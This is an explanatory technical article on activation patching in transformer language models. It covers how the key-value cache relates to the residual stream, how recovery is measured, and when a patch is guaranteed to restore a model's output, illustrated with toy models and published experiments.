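# What activation patching can and cannot localise when a model keeps state outside the residual stream

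## The residual stream, the key-value cache and activation patching

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal values of a neural network cause a given output. A researcher runs a model on two inputs that lead to different answers, copies one internal value from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour through its internal computations. Researchers also call it interchange intervention, resample ablation or causal tracing.

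Language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Most are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. To write text, the model produces one token, takes it as new input, and repeats the process. It keeps some results from earlier rounds in memory to avoid recomputing them. A value that affects the output can therefore be in the vectors the model is computing now or in these stored results, and patching the current vectors may leave the stored results unchanged.

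### One token through a decoder layer

For the token at position p of a prompt, the model looks up a vector called the embedding, which has 2,560 entries in Google's small open model Gemma 3-4B. Each attention block and each MLP then adds its output to this vector, making it a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. A layer passes information to later layers by adding to the stream, which does no processing itself. Each position has one residual vector at each layer, so a ten-token prompt in a 34-layer model produces 350 of them, counting the embeddings.

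Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, set out the equations for a layer of current design. In order, they are:

1. **Normalisation.** The layer divides the residual vector h by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Doubling h leaves the result unchanged.
2. **Projection.** Three learned matrices turn the normalised vector into three shorter ones: a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer then rotates the query and the key by angles that depend on the position p, which gives attention a sense of word order. The value gets no rotation.
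3. **Attention weights.** The layer compares the query at p with the key at every position up to and including p. The weight on position j is exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where d is the length of a key. The weights are positive and sum to 1.
4. **Weighted sum.** The layer multiplies each position's value by its weight and adds up the products. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two positions, the sum is nine parts the first value and one part the second.
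5. **First addition.** Several attention heads, each with its own matrices, carry out steps 2 to 4 in parallel. The layer joins their results, multiplies them by an output matrix and adds the product to h.
6. **MLP and second addition.** The layer normalises the new h, feeds it through the MLP and adds the output. The sum is the residual vector that the next layer receives.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual vector at the final position by a vocabulary matrix, which gives each possible next token a score called a logit. A softmax (the same exponentiate-and-divide operation as in step 3) then turns the logits into probabilities.

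Information moves between positions only in steps 3 and 4. Everything else in the layer works on one position at a time, so an earlier word can affect the residual vector at p only through the keys and values at its own position.

### Prefill and one decoding step

Generation begins with prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. *PatchKV* (2026) describes prefill as producing one key and one value per layer and token, which the model stores in the key-value cache and reads during decoding. Each decoding step takes in one new token.

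The machine-learning writer Raschka, in *kv cache*, follows a two-word prompt, "Time flies", after which the model picks "fast". The next step has only "fast" as its input. At every layer, its working parts come from these places:

| | "Time" and "flies" | "fast" |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vector | absent from this step | new computation |
| Query | absent from this step | new computation |
| Key and value | read from the cache | new computation, then added to the cache |
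| Attention weights | absent from this step | new computation, over all three keys |
| MLP output | absent from this step | new computation |

The model computed residual vectors for "Time" and "flies" during prefill. In a basic implementation, it has discarded them by the time it processes "fast" and keeps only the two words' keys and values. Their old queries aren't needed either, because each position uses its query only to gather its own information, and those two positions have already done so.

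The model can reuse stored keys and values because no position can draw on a later one. Adding "fast" after "Time" cannot change anything the model computed for "Time". *Caching*, a page in Hugging Face's software library documentation, gives this as the reason old keys and values can stay as they are. Replacing a passage in the middle of a prompt, however, can make the stored keys and values of every later token out of date, even if those tokens are unchanged, because above the first layer these vectors depend on everything that came before.

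In principle the cache buys speed and nothing else. Raschka generated 200 tokens with a 124-million-parameter model, once with a cache and once without. The cached version ran about five times as fast and the text came out exactly the same. (Some newer architectures replace the growing cache with a recurrent state, a store of fixed size that the model updates at each token.)

### The three runs of a patching experiment

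Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with a question of fact.

The donor run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose correct continuation is "Paris", and the researcher saves its internal values. The recipient run processes "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The patched run repeats the recipient's prompt, but the researcher overwrites the model's value at one chosen place with the value from the donor run and lets the computation continue. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the value at that place carries some of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

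Most of the literature calls the two starting runs "clean" and "corrupted". "Donor" and "recipient" are safer names, because in some experiments neither run is corrupted.

A single patch gives little information, so researchers usually sweep over the whole model. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes a sweep over the residual stream of GPT-2 Small with the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right answer is "Mary". In the other prompt, the second "John" becomes "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Nanda overwrote the residual vector at one layer and one position, noted the effect, and repeated this for every layer and position. In the early layers, only the patch at the changed name restored the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last word of the sentence and stayed there. Patching the words before the changed name had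 no effect, because both runs compute identical vectors for them.

Activation patching traces only the information that differs between the two prompts, so it misses anything they share, even if the model relies on it heavily. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces the landmark, while swapping an English sentence for its Italian translation traces the language.

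### Measuring recovery

Patches seldom flip an answer outright, so a researcher needs a scale. One common choice starts from the logit difference, the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the recipient's answer:

recovery = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 4 in the donor run and −3 in the recipient run. A patch that raises the recipient's difference to 2.6 recovers 5.6 of the 7-point gap, or 80%. Recovery is 100% if the patch closes the gap fully and 0% if it has no effect.

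The other common measure takes in the whole vocabulary. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q is the sum of P·log(P/Q) over all tokens. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, a study of the numerical differences between generation with and without a cache, compare the divergence between two runs before and after a patch:

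recovery = (KL before − KL after) / KL before

If the divergence falls from 0.50 to 0.10, recovery is again 80%. If it rises to 0.60, recovery is −20%, because the patch has moved the output further from the donor's. Both measures can be arbitrarily negative, but recovery by divergence cannot exceed 100%, because divergence cannot drop below zero. Recovery by logit difference exceeds 100% if the logit difference in favour of "Paris" is larger in the patched run than in the donor run.

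Logit difference and KL divergence can disagree about the same patch. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the model, and so flattens its predictions, will lower the logit of the recipient's answer and look like partial recovery by logit difference. They advise checking the logits of the donor's and recipient's answers separately. KL divergence detects any departure from the donor's output, but this includes changes unrelated to the question. Raw probabilities are worse than either measure for fine comparisons, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

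### Clean into corrupted, and the reverse

Copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the clean values they replace were necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show why the two tests are not symmetric.

The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's output recovers "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word in the clean run breaks the completion, so this experiment identifies every component, whereas restoration identifies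 only the neuron.

The results are reversed when either of two components can produce the answer alone. Corrupting one then leaves the answer intact, while restoring one is enough to recover it. Real models have this kind of redundancy in backup attention heads, which take over when the usual heads fail, although Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for only about 70% of the loss.

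The neuron in the toy circuit also shows that a full recovery reveals little about where the difference first arose. The neuron's output already reflects all the upstream computation, so restoring it succeeds wherever the difference began. A full recovery does establish that the patched values together carry enough of the difference to determine the output. In the limiting case, they form a cut set, meaning that every causal path to the output passes through them.

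### Causal tracing and the question of stored state

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did much to establish the practice of patching the residual stream when they introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Space Needle", then restored single residual vectors to see which would make the model predict "Seattle" again. On average across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points.

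Heimersheim and Nanda still recommend starting with the residual stream before moving on to smaller components. But later results have weakened the case that a fact is stored at a fixed location in the middle layers. When Zhang and Nanda swapped prompts instead of adding noise, the MLP peak that had marked this location was only a fifth to a half as high. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* that for most of the facts they tested in two newer models, at least one alternative set of layers could retrieve the fact.

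In causal tracing, each run processes the complete prompt in one pass, so restoring a vector changes the keys and values computed at its position in the layers above, and later positions pick up the change. In a decoding step, however, the keys and values of earlier positions are already in the cache, so patching the new token's residual vector does not change them.

Chodavarapu and Xu copied hidden states from runs with a cache into runs without one, and on average the outputs came no closer together. They concluded that the cause of the difference must lie in the cache. Qasim and colleagues argue that the cache holds nothing the residual stream lacks, since every key and value is a fixed function of a residual vector. If they are right, it is hard to see how a patch on the residual stream could miss a cause in the cache. What can we conclude when overwriting the hidden states changes nothing,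 although something inside the model must be causing the difference?

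## In what sense the cache lies outside the residual stream

Whether a patch on the residual stream can miss a cause in the cache depends on what "outside" means. The cache of a standard transformer contains no information that the residual vectors lack, because a fixed formula computes every stored key and value from a residual vector. The cache is outside in time, however, because during generation the model wrote the entries for all earlier tokens before the patch acts. It can also be slightly outside numerically, because recomputing an entry in a different order may round to a different number. Qasim and colleagues base their argument on the shared information, whereas Chodavarapu and Xu start from the rounding differences.

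### Rebuilding keys and values from residual vectors

Let h be the residual vector that enters a layer at position p. The key and value that the layer stores for that position are

k = rotate(norm(h) · W_K, p)

v = norm(h) · W_V

The two matrices and the constants inside the normalisation are fixed after training, so k and v depend only on h and the position number p. The stored pair therefore cannot contain anything about the prompt that h lacks. But h can contain information that the pair lacks. In Gemma 3-4B, h has 2,560 entries, while the keys and values that a layer stores for one token have a total of 2,048.

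Qasim and colleagues tested these identities on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They ran a 24-token prompt and saved the residual vectors entering each layer, along with the cached keys and values. They then recomputed the keys and values from the residual vectors and compared each number with its cached counterpart. In the five models whose layers all attend to the whole prefix, the largest difference was exactly zero, even when they changed the number format. The recomputation applies the same operation to the same input, so the test mainly confirms that the formula has no hidden input.

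In the sixth model, Gemma 3-4B, five of the 34 layers attend to all the preceding text, and these also showed zero error. The other 29 use sliding-window attention, in which a token attends only to a limited stretch of recent text. Their values matched exactly but their keys did not. Qasim and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the rotation, which they think uses positions counted from the start of the window instead of the start of the text.

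This explanation does not fit their own experiment. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the window is 1,024 tokens long, so a 24-token prompt never leaves it and both ways of counting give the same positions. The technical report does suggest another candidate. Gemma's sliding-window layers rotate keys with a base frequency of 10,000 and its global layers with 1,000,000. Code that used the global setting everywhere would get the keys wrong in exactly those 29 layers and leave every value correct, because values receive no rotation. (Qasim and colleagues also report a key error below 10⁻¹⁷ for Gemma at five prompt lengths from 16 to 256 tokens. That is hard to square with the mismatch unless those runs covered only the global layers.)

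A fault of this kind might also explain the worst result in the paper. Qasim and colleagues replaced the cache with layer-by-layer recomputation and ran 500 questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible of four endings to a short passage. The five full-attention models gave the same answer to every question as they had with the cache, but Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is chance level. They conclude that their method works only for global attention layers. But in a separate test, Gemma produced the same 30 tokens with a cache as it did when it reran the whole sequence at every step. So recomputation can work for Gemma, and the drop on HellaSwag is poor evidence that its cache holds anything that can't be recomputed.

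Some newer models require a change to the formula. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* lists key-value sharing in Gemma 4 among recent design changes. When a layer reuses the keys and values of an earlier layer, they are a function of the residual vector that entered the earlier layer, and the later layer's own residual vector may not determine them. The information still comes from the residual stream, but at an earlier layer.

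### One vector per token or one per layer

The identities use a different h at every layer. Qasim and colleagues make the stronger claim that a single residual vector per token is enough to rebuild the keys and values at all layers. Their memory-saving scheme, KV-Direct, relies on this claim. They report that it uses 5 KB per token for Gemma 3-4B, compared with 136 KB for the cache.

In the prompt "Time flies", the embedding of "flies" determines its key and value in the first layer. Its key and value in the second layer depend on the vector entering that layer, which also contains what the first layer's attention brought over from "Time" and the output of the first layer's MLP. Each further layer mixes in more of the prefix. A program that has stored only the embeddings must therefore repeat prefill, running attention and the MLPs over the whole prompt again, to get the deeper keys and values.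 Storing token IDs would work equally well, since each embedding can be looked up from its ID. If the program stored vectors from the middle of the network, it could rebuild the keys and values in later layers, but it would have to invert the earlier layers to recover the keys and values there.

Work on reusing caches shows the same dependence on context. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CacheBlend*, point out that a cache computed for a passage on its own cannot be used directly when other text comes before the passage, because its entries were computed without attention to that text. In Pustovit's *Knowledge Packs* (2026), a model that read two passages together answered 84.0% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 78.0% when Pustovit computed a cache for each passage separately and joined the two, and rose to 84.5% when the model processed the second passage with the first one's cache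 already in place. Joining the separate caches also gave both passages the same position numbers, so missing context may not account for the whole six-point drop.

A program can avoid the rerun by storing the residual vector of every layer, but this takes far more memory. The table gives kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number. The figures for the cache and the single vector come from Qasim and colleagues, and the last column is the single-vector figure multiplied by the number of layers.

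| Model | Layers | Key-value cache | One residual vector | One residual vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 30 | 22.5 | 1.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 12.0 | 1.8 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 112.0 | 2.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 28.0 | 3.0 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 34 | 136.0 | 5.0 | 170.0 |

The remaining model, a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, has the same figures as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Only Qwen3-0.6B would save memory by storing the residual vectors for every layer instead of the cache. In the other models, several query heads share one key and one value, which makes the cache smaller than the residual vectors it is computed from.

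Engineers who rebuild caches save something for each layer. Gao, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Fast State Restoration in LLM Serving with HCache*, save the hidden states between layers and project them back into keys and values when a conversation resumes. Restoring the cache this way avoids rerunning attention and the MLPs, and the saved states take half the space of the cache in models whose attention heads don't share keys and values. Tomar, Hooper and colleagues (2025), in *XQuant*, store one tensor per layer instead of separate keys and values. For models with shared heads, they first project that tensor into a smaller space.

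*BellowsKV* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) comes closest to a single vector. Zhang and Chen found that adjacent layers have similar hidden states, with cosine similarities of up to 0.87 in a Llama model and 0.82 in a Qwen model, but almost unrelated keys. Their method compresses the hidden states of two or four neighbouring layers into one vector for keys and one for values, from which each layer recovers its own approximate keys and values. At 13 to 14 times compression, the models kept 97 to 98% of their accuracy. This is a good result for compression, but the recovered keys are only approximate, even across four layers.

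KV-Direct reproduced the cached output perfectly because its prototype recomputes everything, so each layer's own residual vector is available when the layer needs it. The perfect match supports the identities but does not test the claim about one vector per token. The paper's speed comparison has a similar gap, because its compute formula counts the two projections that turn a residual vector into a key and a value but omits the attention and MLP work needed to obtain that vector.

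### Stored and recomputed numbers

A stored key and a recomputed key are mathematically equal, but their computed values can differ in the last digits. Software may add up the same products in a different order when it processes one new token than when it processes the whole sequence, and the order affects rounding. For example, the 16-bit format FP16 can represent only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, because the sum rounds back down each time, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050.

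The reconstruction test by Qasim and colleagues could not detect such rounding differences if both sides of the comparison performed the same additions in the same order. Their generation test was more likely to detect them. Each of the six models answered "Explain why the sky is blue in simple terms" twice, once with a cache and once by rerunning the full sequence for every token, and all 30 tokens matched for every model. However, this does not show that the logits were identical, because a rounding difference changes a token only when two candidates are nearly tied, and 30 tokens on one prompt offer few near-ties.

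Pustovit ran a larger test of a related claim, that a cache computed for a text in advance can replace the text. Caching is possible because no position can depend on a later one, and the proof uses the same fact. A question added after the text therefore does not change the text's keys or values at any layer. The text must be an exact prefix, with the same tokens in the same positions.

Pustovit's experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require combining facts from two paragraphs. The model received two retrieved paragraphs per question, either as ordinary text or as a precomputed cache. With either input, Qwen3-8B answered 65.2% of 500 questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 61.5% of 200. Pustovit reports that the outputs were byte-identical in all 700 comparisons. The models ran in FP16, and any rounding differences between the two methods were too small to change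 an answer.

The result depends heavily on formatting. Chat models use a chat template, which puts special marker tokens around each message. When Pustovit cached the paragraphs without these markers, accuracy dropped by 6.0 percentage points on Qwen and 5.5 on Llama. Applying the template separately to the two halves of the prompt duplicated some opening tokens on Llama and lowered accuracy by another 1.5 points. An experimenter who missed either mistake could easily conclude that a cache and a text carry different information, when the model had received two different token sequences. Pustovit recommends checking that the sequences are identical before drawing conclusions.

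That advice seems to apply to a later experiment in the same paper. On 200 questions, answers from cached paragraphs averaged 35 words and were 72.5% accurate, while answers from text averaged 11 words and were 73.0% accurate. Rounding is unlikely to have made the answers three times as long. The prompts or settings probably differed, so this comparison should not count for or against the equivalence.

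### How far the sufficiency proposition reaches

Besides the identities, Qasim and colleagues make a claim about the residual stream as a whole. Pick any layer ℓ and collect the residual vectors entering it at all T positions of the prompt. The proposition is that these vectors determine the model's prediction:

next-token distribution = F(h₁, h₂, …, h_T)

Here F stands for everything the model does from layer ℓ onwards. The layers below ℓ affect the prediction only through these vectors. The paper calls the residual stream a Markov state, meaning that once it is known, the earlier steps add no information about the prediction.

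One experiment used the donor prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and the recipient prompt "What language is spoken in France?" At each of the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M in turn, it replaced the recipient's whole residual stream with the donor's and let the model continue. The output was "Canberra" every time, and its KL divergence from the donor's output was exactly zero. Patching each of the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the same result. Correct code had to produce this result, because after the replacement the remaining layers process the same numbers as in the donor run. The experiment is a sound check of the patching code, but it adds little evidence about language models beyond what their architecture implies.

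The proposition holds only for the vectors at every position taken together. If the researchers had replaced only the vector at the question mark, halfway up the network, the layers above would still have read keys and values from the position of "France", and the model might not have answered "Canberra".

*When Hidden States Drift* (Liu, Shen et al., 2026) explains why one position is a poor substitute for all of them. Attention gathers what the current token needs for the next prediction. An earlier word with an attention weight of 0.01 adds almost nothing to the sum, even if it becomes important three tokens later. The cache keeps that word's key and value, unscaled by the attention weight.

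Liu and colleagues tested the idea on speculative decoding, where a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them. Performance declined less on the later tokens for draft models that read Qwen3-8B's cache than for those that read only its hidden states, but the overall speed gain was marginal. Liu and colleagues accept that keys and values are simple functions of hidden states. Their finding is compatible with the proposition, which assumes access to every position.

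During generation, a patch does not have that access. Researchers usually intervene through a hook, a function attached to a layer that can read or overwrite its output. In a decoding step, a hook on the residual stream sees one vector, the new token's, written h_t below. For this step, the proposition has to take a different form:

next-token distribution = G(h_t, cached keys and values of earlier positions from layer ℓ upwards)

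The cached entries replace the earlier residual vectors as an input, alongside h_t. Patching h_t at a middle layer therefore leaves those cached entries unchanged.

There is a second limit, which applies even when a patch during prefill replaces every position. The proposition covers the next token and no others. Take the SmolLM2 experiment with the patch at layer 15, counting from 0, and suppose the model stores its keys and values as usual. The cache then contains:

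| Layers | Keys and values in the cache come from |
|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | the question about France |
| 15 to 29 | the question about Australia |

The first output token matches the donor's. That token then enters at layer 0 as new input, and in layers 0 to 14 it attends to keys and values from the question about France. Its residual vector can therefore differ from the donor's at layer 15, so the second output token can differ too. Patching at a higher layer leaves more of the recipient's cache entries unchanged. Only a patch at layer 0, which amounts to swapping the prompt, makes the whole cache match the donor's.

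The keys and values at every layer, together with the newest token and its position, determine the whole continuation (if the model samples at random, the random numbers are also needed). The residual vectors at every layer could replace the keys and values. A single layer's residual vectors are enough for the current prediction, but later predictions also depend on the layers below, because the model runs each new token through them.

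### Redundant information and causal role

Qasim and colleagues conclude that the cache is a shortcut for computation and that information can reside only in the residual stream. They are right about information in an ordinary run, but the cache could still play a causal role.

A value can have a causal effect on a model's answer even if it can be computed from something else. Every residual vector is a fixed function of the prompt's tokens, yet patching the residual stream often changes the answer.

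The relevant chain during a decoding step is:

past residual vectors → cached keys and values → next token

Someone who knows the past residual vectors learns nothing more from the cache, so the conditional entropy H(cache | past residual vectors) is zero. The cache can still mediate the causal effect of those vectors, because mediation concerns what happens when someone changes the cache and leaves the vectors as they were. Later positions read the past only through the cache, so changing it can change the model's output.

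Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 0.9 on one earlier token and 0.1 on another, and their cached values are 10 and 0. The weighted sum is 9. Overwriting the 10 with 0 makes the sum 0. This edit doesn't change the earlier tokens' residual vectors, which a basic implementation has already discarded. It does change the new token's residual vector, because the layer adds the head's contribution to it, and through that vector the edit can affect the output.

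Pustovit changed the style of the code a real model wrote by adding a computed difference to its cached values alone. Such an edit also breaks the identities, because a modified value need not be the projection of any residual vector the model computed. The cache can then hold information that the residual stream never had. Lossy compression has a similar effect on a smaller scale. The redundancy that Qasim and colleagues describe holds only for an unaltered cache.

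In an unaltered run, the cached keys and values are computed from past residual vectors, so the cache can be rebuilt from them. The cache is also the only route by which those vectors influence the new token. If a program kept the old residual vectors in memory and overwrote them after prefill, the next token would not change unless the program also recomputed the keys and values.

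## When a patch must restore the output and when it need not

A patch is certain to restore the output only if it covers every route by which the difference between the two runs can reach it. A graph of these routes shows, before the experiment, which patches must succeed. The result of any other patch depends on how the particular model spreads information over its layers and positions.

### The computation as a graph

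*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats a transformer as a causal model in the form of a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never loop back. For patching, it helps to give each internal value its own node and to draw an arrow from A to B if the model uses A directly to compute B. Let h(ℓ, p) be the residual vector that leaves layer ℓ at position p, with h(0, p) as the embedding. Let kv(ℓ, p) be the key and value that layer ℓ computes at that position. In a model with L layers, the arrows are:

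- token(p) → h(0, p)
- h(ℓ−1, p) → h(ℓ, p)
- h(ℓ−1, p) → kv(ℓ, p)
- kv(ℓ, p) → h(ℓ, p′), where p′ is p or any later position
- h(L, p) → logits(p) → token(p+1), for tokens that the model generates

Apart from keys and values, the only route from one position to another is a token that the model has emitted.

Each decoding step adds a column of nodes to the graph for the new position. With a cache, the program computes each column once, and later columns use its stored keys and values. Without a cache, the program recomputes every column at every step, so an accurate graph has a separate copy of the columns for each step, and only the tokens connect one copy to the next. Computing with or without a cache gives the same values in an unpatched run, apart from rounding, but can give different values in a patched run.

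*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines two ways of patching such a graph. A vertex patch overwrites a value for every node that uses it, while an edge patch overwrites it for only one of those nodes. Patching all the edges that leave a vertex is the same as patching the vertex. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) uses the distinction to separate a value's total effect on the output from its direct effect, which excludes anything that passes through intermediate values. A patch on a residual vector is normally a vertex patch, so it changes the next layer's key and value at that position as well as the residual vector that layer produces there.

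### The cut-set condition

A cut set is a set of values that together block every path from the original difference to the output. In a deterministic model, overwriting the whole cut set with values from one donor run gives exactly 100% recovery.

To see why, call a value "sheltered" if every path to it from a differing token passes through the patched set. The patched values themselves count as sheltered, and so does the output, because the set is a cut set. Now go through the sheltered values in the order in which the model computes them:

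1. A patched value equals the donor's because the researcher put it there.
2. An unpatched token is sheltered only if it is the same in both runs, so it equals the donor's too.
3. Any other sheltered value has only sheltered inputs, because an open path to one of its inputs would continue to the value itself. Those inputs already equal the donor's, and the same operation on the same numbers gives the same result.

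The output is the last value in this sequence, so it equals the donor's. The argument holds only if the patch uses whole vectors from a single donor run and the remaining computation is the same in both runs, including position numbers and rounding. If the model samples its tokens, the condition guarantees the same probabilities as in the donor run, but not the same token.

The embeddings of all the differing tokens form a cut set. So do the residual vectors of all positions at a single layer, which is the sufficiency proposition of Qasim and colleagues. In a cached decoding step, the new token's vector forms a cut set only together with the cached keys and values that the layers above it have yet to read.

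A patch that misses even one path has no guaranteed result. Suppose two paths carry the same number x to the output, where the model adds their contributions. One path multiplies x by w and the other by 1 − w. Patching only the first path then recovers w times the difference between the two runs' outputs, and w can be any number. If w is 1.5, patching only the first path recovers 150% of the difference, and patching only the second recovers −50%.

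In real models too, the size of a patch is a poor guide to how much of the output it restores. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M long strings of the symbols B and C and measured how the balance between the two shifted its preference between two answer words. When all the Bs came first, patching one of the model's 384 attention heads at the final position closed 97% of the gap between the two conditions, but when the Cs came first, patching twelve heads closed only 76%. They also patched their selected heads at the positions of the symbols instead of the final position, and the recovery was between −0.6% and 0.6%. They caution that even a high recovery doesn't prove the chosen heads sufficient, because the rest of the network keeps running during the patch.

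Patching part of a vector can even change the output when patching the whole vector does not. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how. For example, a vector might be (1, 0) in the donor run and (−1, 0) in the recipient run. Later layers ignore the first number. The second could change the output, but it is 0 in both runs, so copying the whole vector has no effect. Copying only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) turns the recipient's vector into (0, 1), and the output changes because the second number now has a value it had in neither run. Makelov and colleagues found this effect in the MLP layers of real models, although they consider patches on directions in the residual stream less prone to it.

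### Checks at the final layer

After the final layer, the model only normalises the residual vector at the last position and converts it to logits. No attention follows, so this vector is a cut set for the current step. Overwriting it with the donor's vector must therefore restore the donor's logits completely in any model, whatever the cache contains.

If recovery is below 100%, something is wrong with the experiment. The hook may have changed a copy that the model then discarded, or padding in a batch may have shifted the last position. A vector saved after the final normalisation and written back before it would also fail, because the model would normalise it twice. The only harmless cause is rounding, which can produce a tiny shortfall if the two runs process different numbers of positions at once. Full recovery is the first check to ask for when residual patches fail on average, as they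 did in Chodavarapu and Xu's FP16 experiment.

Two more checks take just as little work. After the final layer, the vector at any earlier position has no path to the next token, so overwriting it must give exactly 0% restoration. A patch that writes back the recipient's own value must change nothing. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use words that a prompt has forbidden, includes a test like this second check. For 250 prompts, it replaced the residual vector or the attention output at the position where the model chooses the word, one layer at a time, in a fresh pass without cached keys or values. Patching nothing reproduced the original probability exactly. The sweep covered the residual stream after every layer, so its last entry also serves as the final-layer check.

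These checks show that the patching code does what the researcher intended, but not how a model works. Without them, an unexpected 0% could be due to a bug.

### A fact that arrives in two parts

A two-layer toy model shows how a patch can restore only part of the output. A fact x sits at an earlier position and is +1 in the donor run and −1 in the recipient run. The last position starts at 0 in both runs, and attention adds 0.3x to it in layer 1 and 0.7x in layer 2. The output is the sum, so it is +1 in the donor run and −1 in the recipient run, a gap of 2.

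| Values overwritten in the recipient run | Output | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Last position, before layer 1 | −1.0 | 0% |
| Last position, after layer 1 | −0.4 | 30% |
| Last position, after layer 2 | +1.0 | 100% |
| Earlier position's value in layer 2 only | +0.4 | 70% |
| Last position after layer 1, plus earlier position's value in layer 2 | +1.0 | 100% |
| Earlier position's residual vector, before layer 1 | +1.0 | 100% |

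If we patch after layer 1, the last position holds the donor's +0.3, but layer 2 still adds the recipient's −0.7. The total is −0.4, which closes 0.6 points of the 2-point gap. If we instead patch the earlier position's value in layer 2, the total is −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4.

The fact is in the residual stream at the earlier position throughout. A patch on the last position before layer 1 recovers nothing because the fact hasn't reached that position yet. Likewise, a recovery of 30% after layer 1 doesn't mean the missing 70% is stored outside the residual stream. In a cached decoding step, though, changing the other 70% separately requires editing the stored value.

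The 30% and the 70% add up to 100% because the toy model only adds. If it instead output "Paris" for a positive total and "Rome" for a negative one, the 30% patch would never change the answer and the 70% patch always would.

### Three-digit addition in Llama 3

In a real model, the transfer can happen almost entirely in one layer. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, gave Llama-3-8B prompts such as "Calculate: 214+305 = ". The model's vocabulary has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it can give the complete answer in one step. Yan took pairs of problems that the model solved correctly and copied residual vectors from one problem (the donor) to the other after a chosen layer. Each patch covered either the last token only or all the other tokens, and succeeded if the model gave the donor's sum.

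| Patch applied after | Last token only | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–16 | 0% | about 99% |
| Layers 17–32 | 100% | about 0% |

Yan then switched off attention from a given layer to the top of the model. Accuracy fell from 100% to about zero when attention was off in layers 17 to 32, but stayed at or above 99.9% when it was off only in layers 18 to 32. These results suggest that the needed information reaches the last token through the attention block of layer 17, although the paper's text puts the boundary at layer 16 in some places and layer 17 in others.

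In terms of the toy model, the last position reads almost everything in one layer. After that layer, its residual vector works as a cut set. The graph still contains paths from the other tokens through later attention blocks, but they carry nothing that matters for this answer. A transformer's structure doesn't guarantee that the patch will succeed until after the final layer, so the 100% success from layer 17 onwards is an empirical finding about Llama-3-8B and addition.

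Neither of the two sets of near-total failures in the same table shows that the sum was missing from the residual stream. Patches on the last token failed in early layers because the information had not yet reached that token, and patches on the other tokens failed in late layers because the last token already had it. Yan warns that the boundary may look different when an answer takes several tokens, because information can move again from earlier positions to later tokens.

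### One-step and persistent patches

How long a patch lasts matters when the answer has several tokens. Suppose a researcher patches once during prefill, overwriting the residual vector after layer ℓ at one prompt position. If the program uses a cache, it stores the altered keys and values that the layers above ℓ compute at that position and possibly at later ones. Every later decoding step reads these entries, so the patch persists without being reapplied.

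Without a cache, the model recomputes the original vector at the patched position, along with the original keys and values, from the tokens at the next step. The patch then affects later steps only through the token it caused the model to emit. A hook that writes the same donor vector into the same position on every pass would make the patch persist.

We can extend the toy model by one step, so that the next token's position reads 0.3x and 0.7x from the earlier position in the same way and reads nothing from the last prompt position. We ignore any influence of the emitted token.

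| Patch applied once, during prefill | First step | Second step, with cache | Second step, without cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last position, after layer 1 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Last position, after layer 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Earlier position's value in layer 2 | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Earlier position's residual vector, before layer 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

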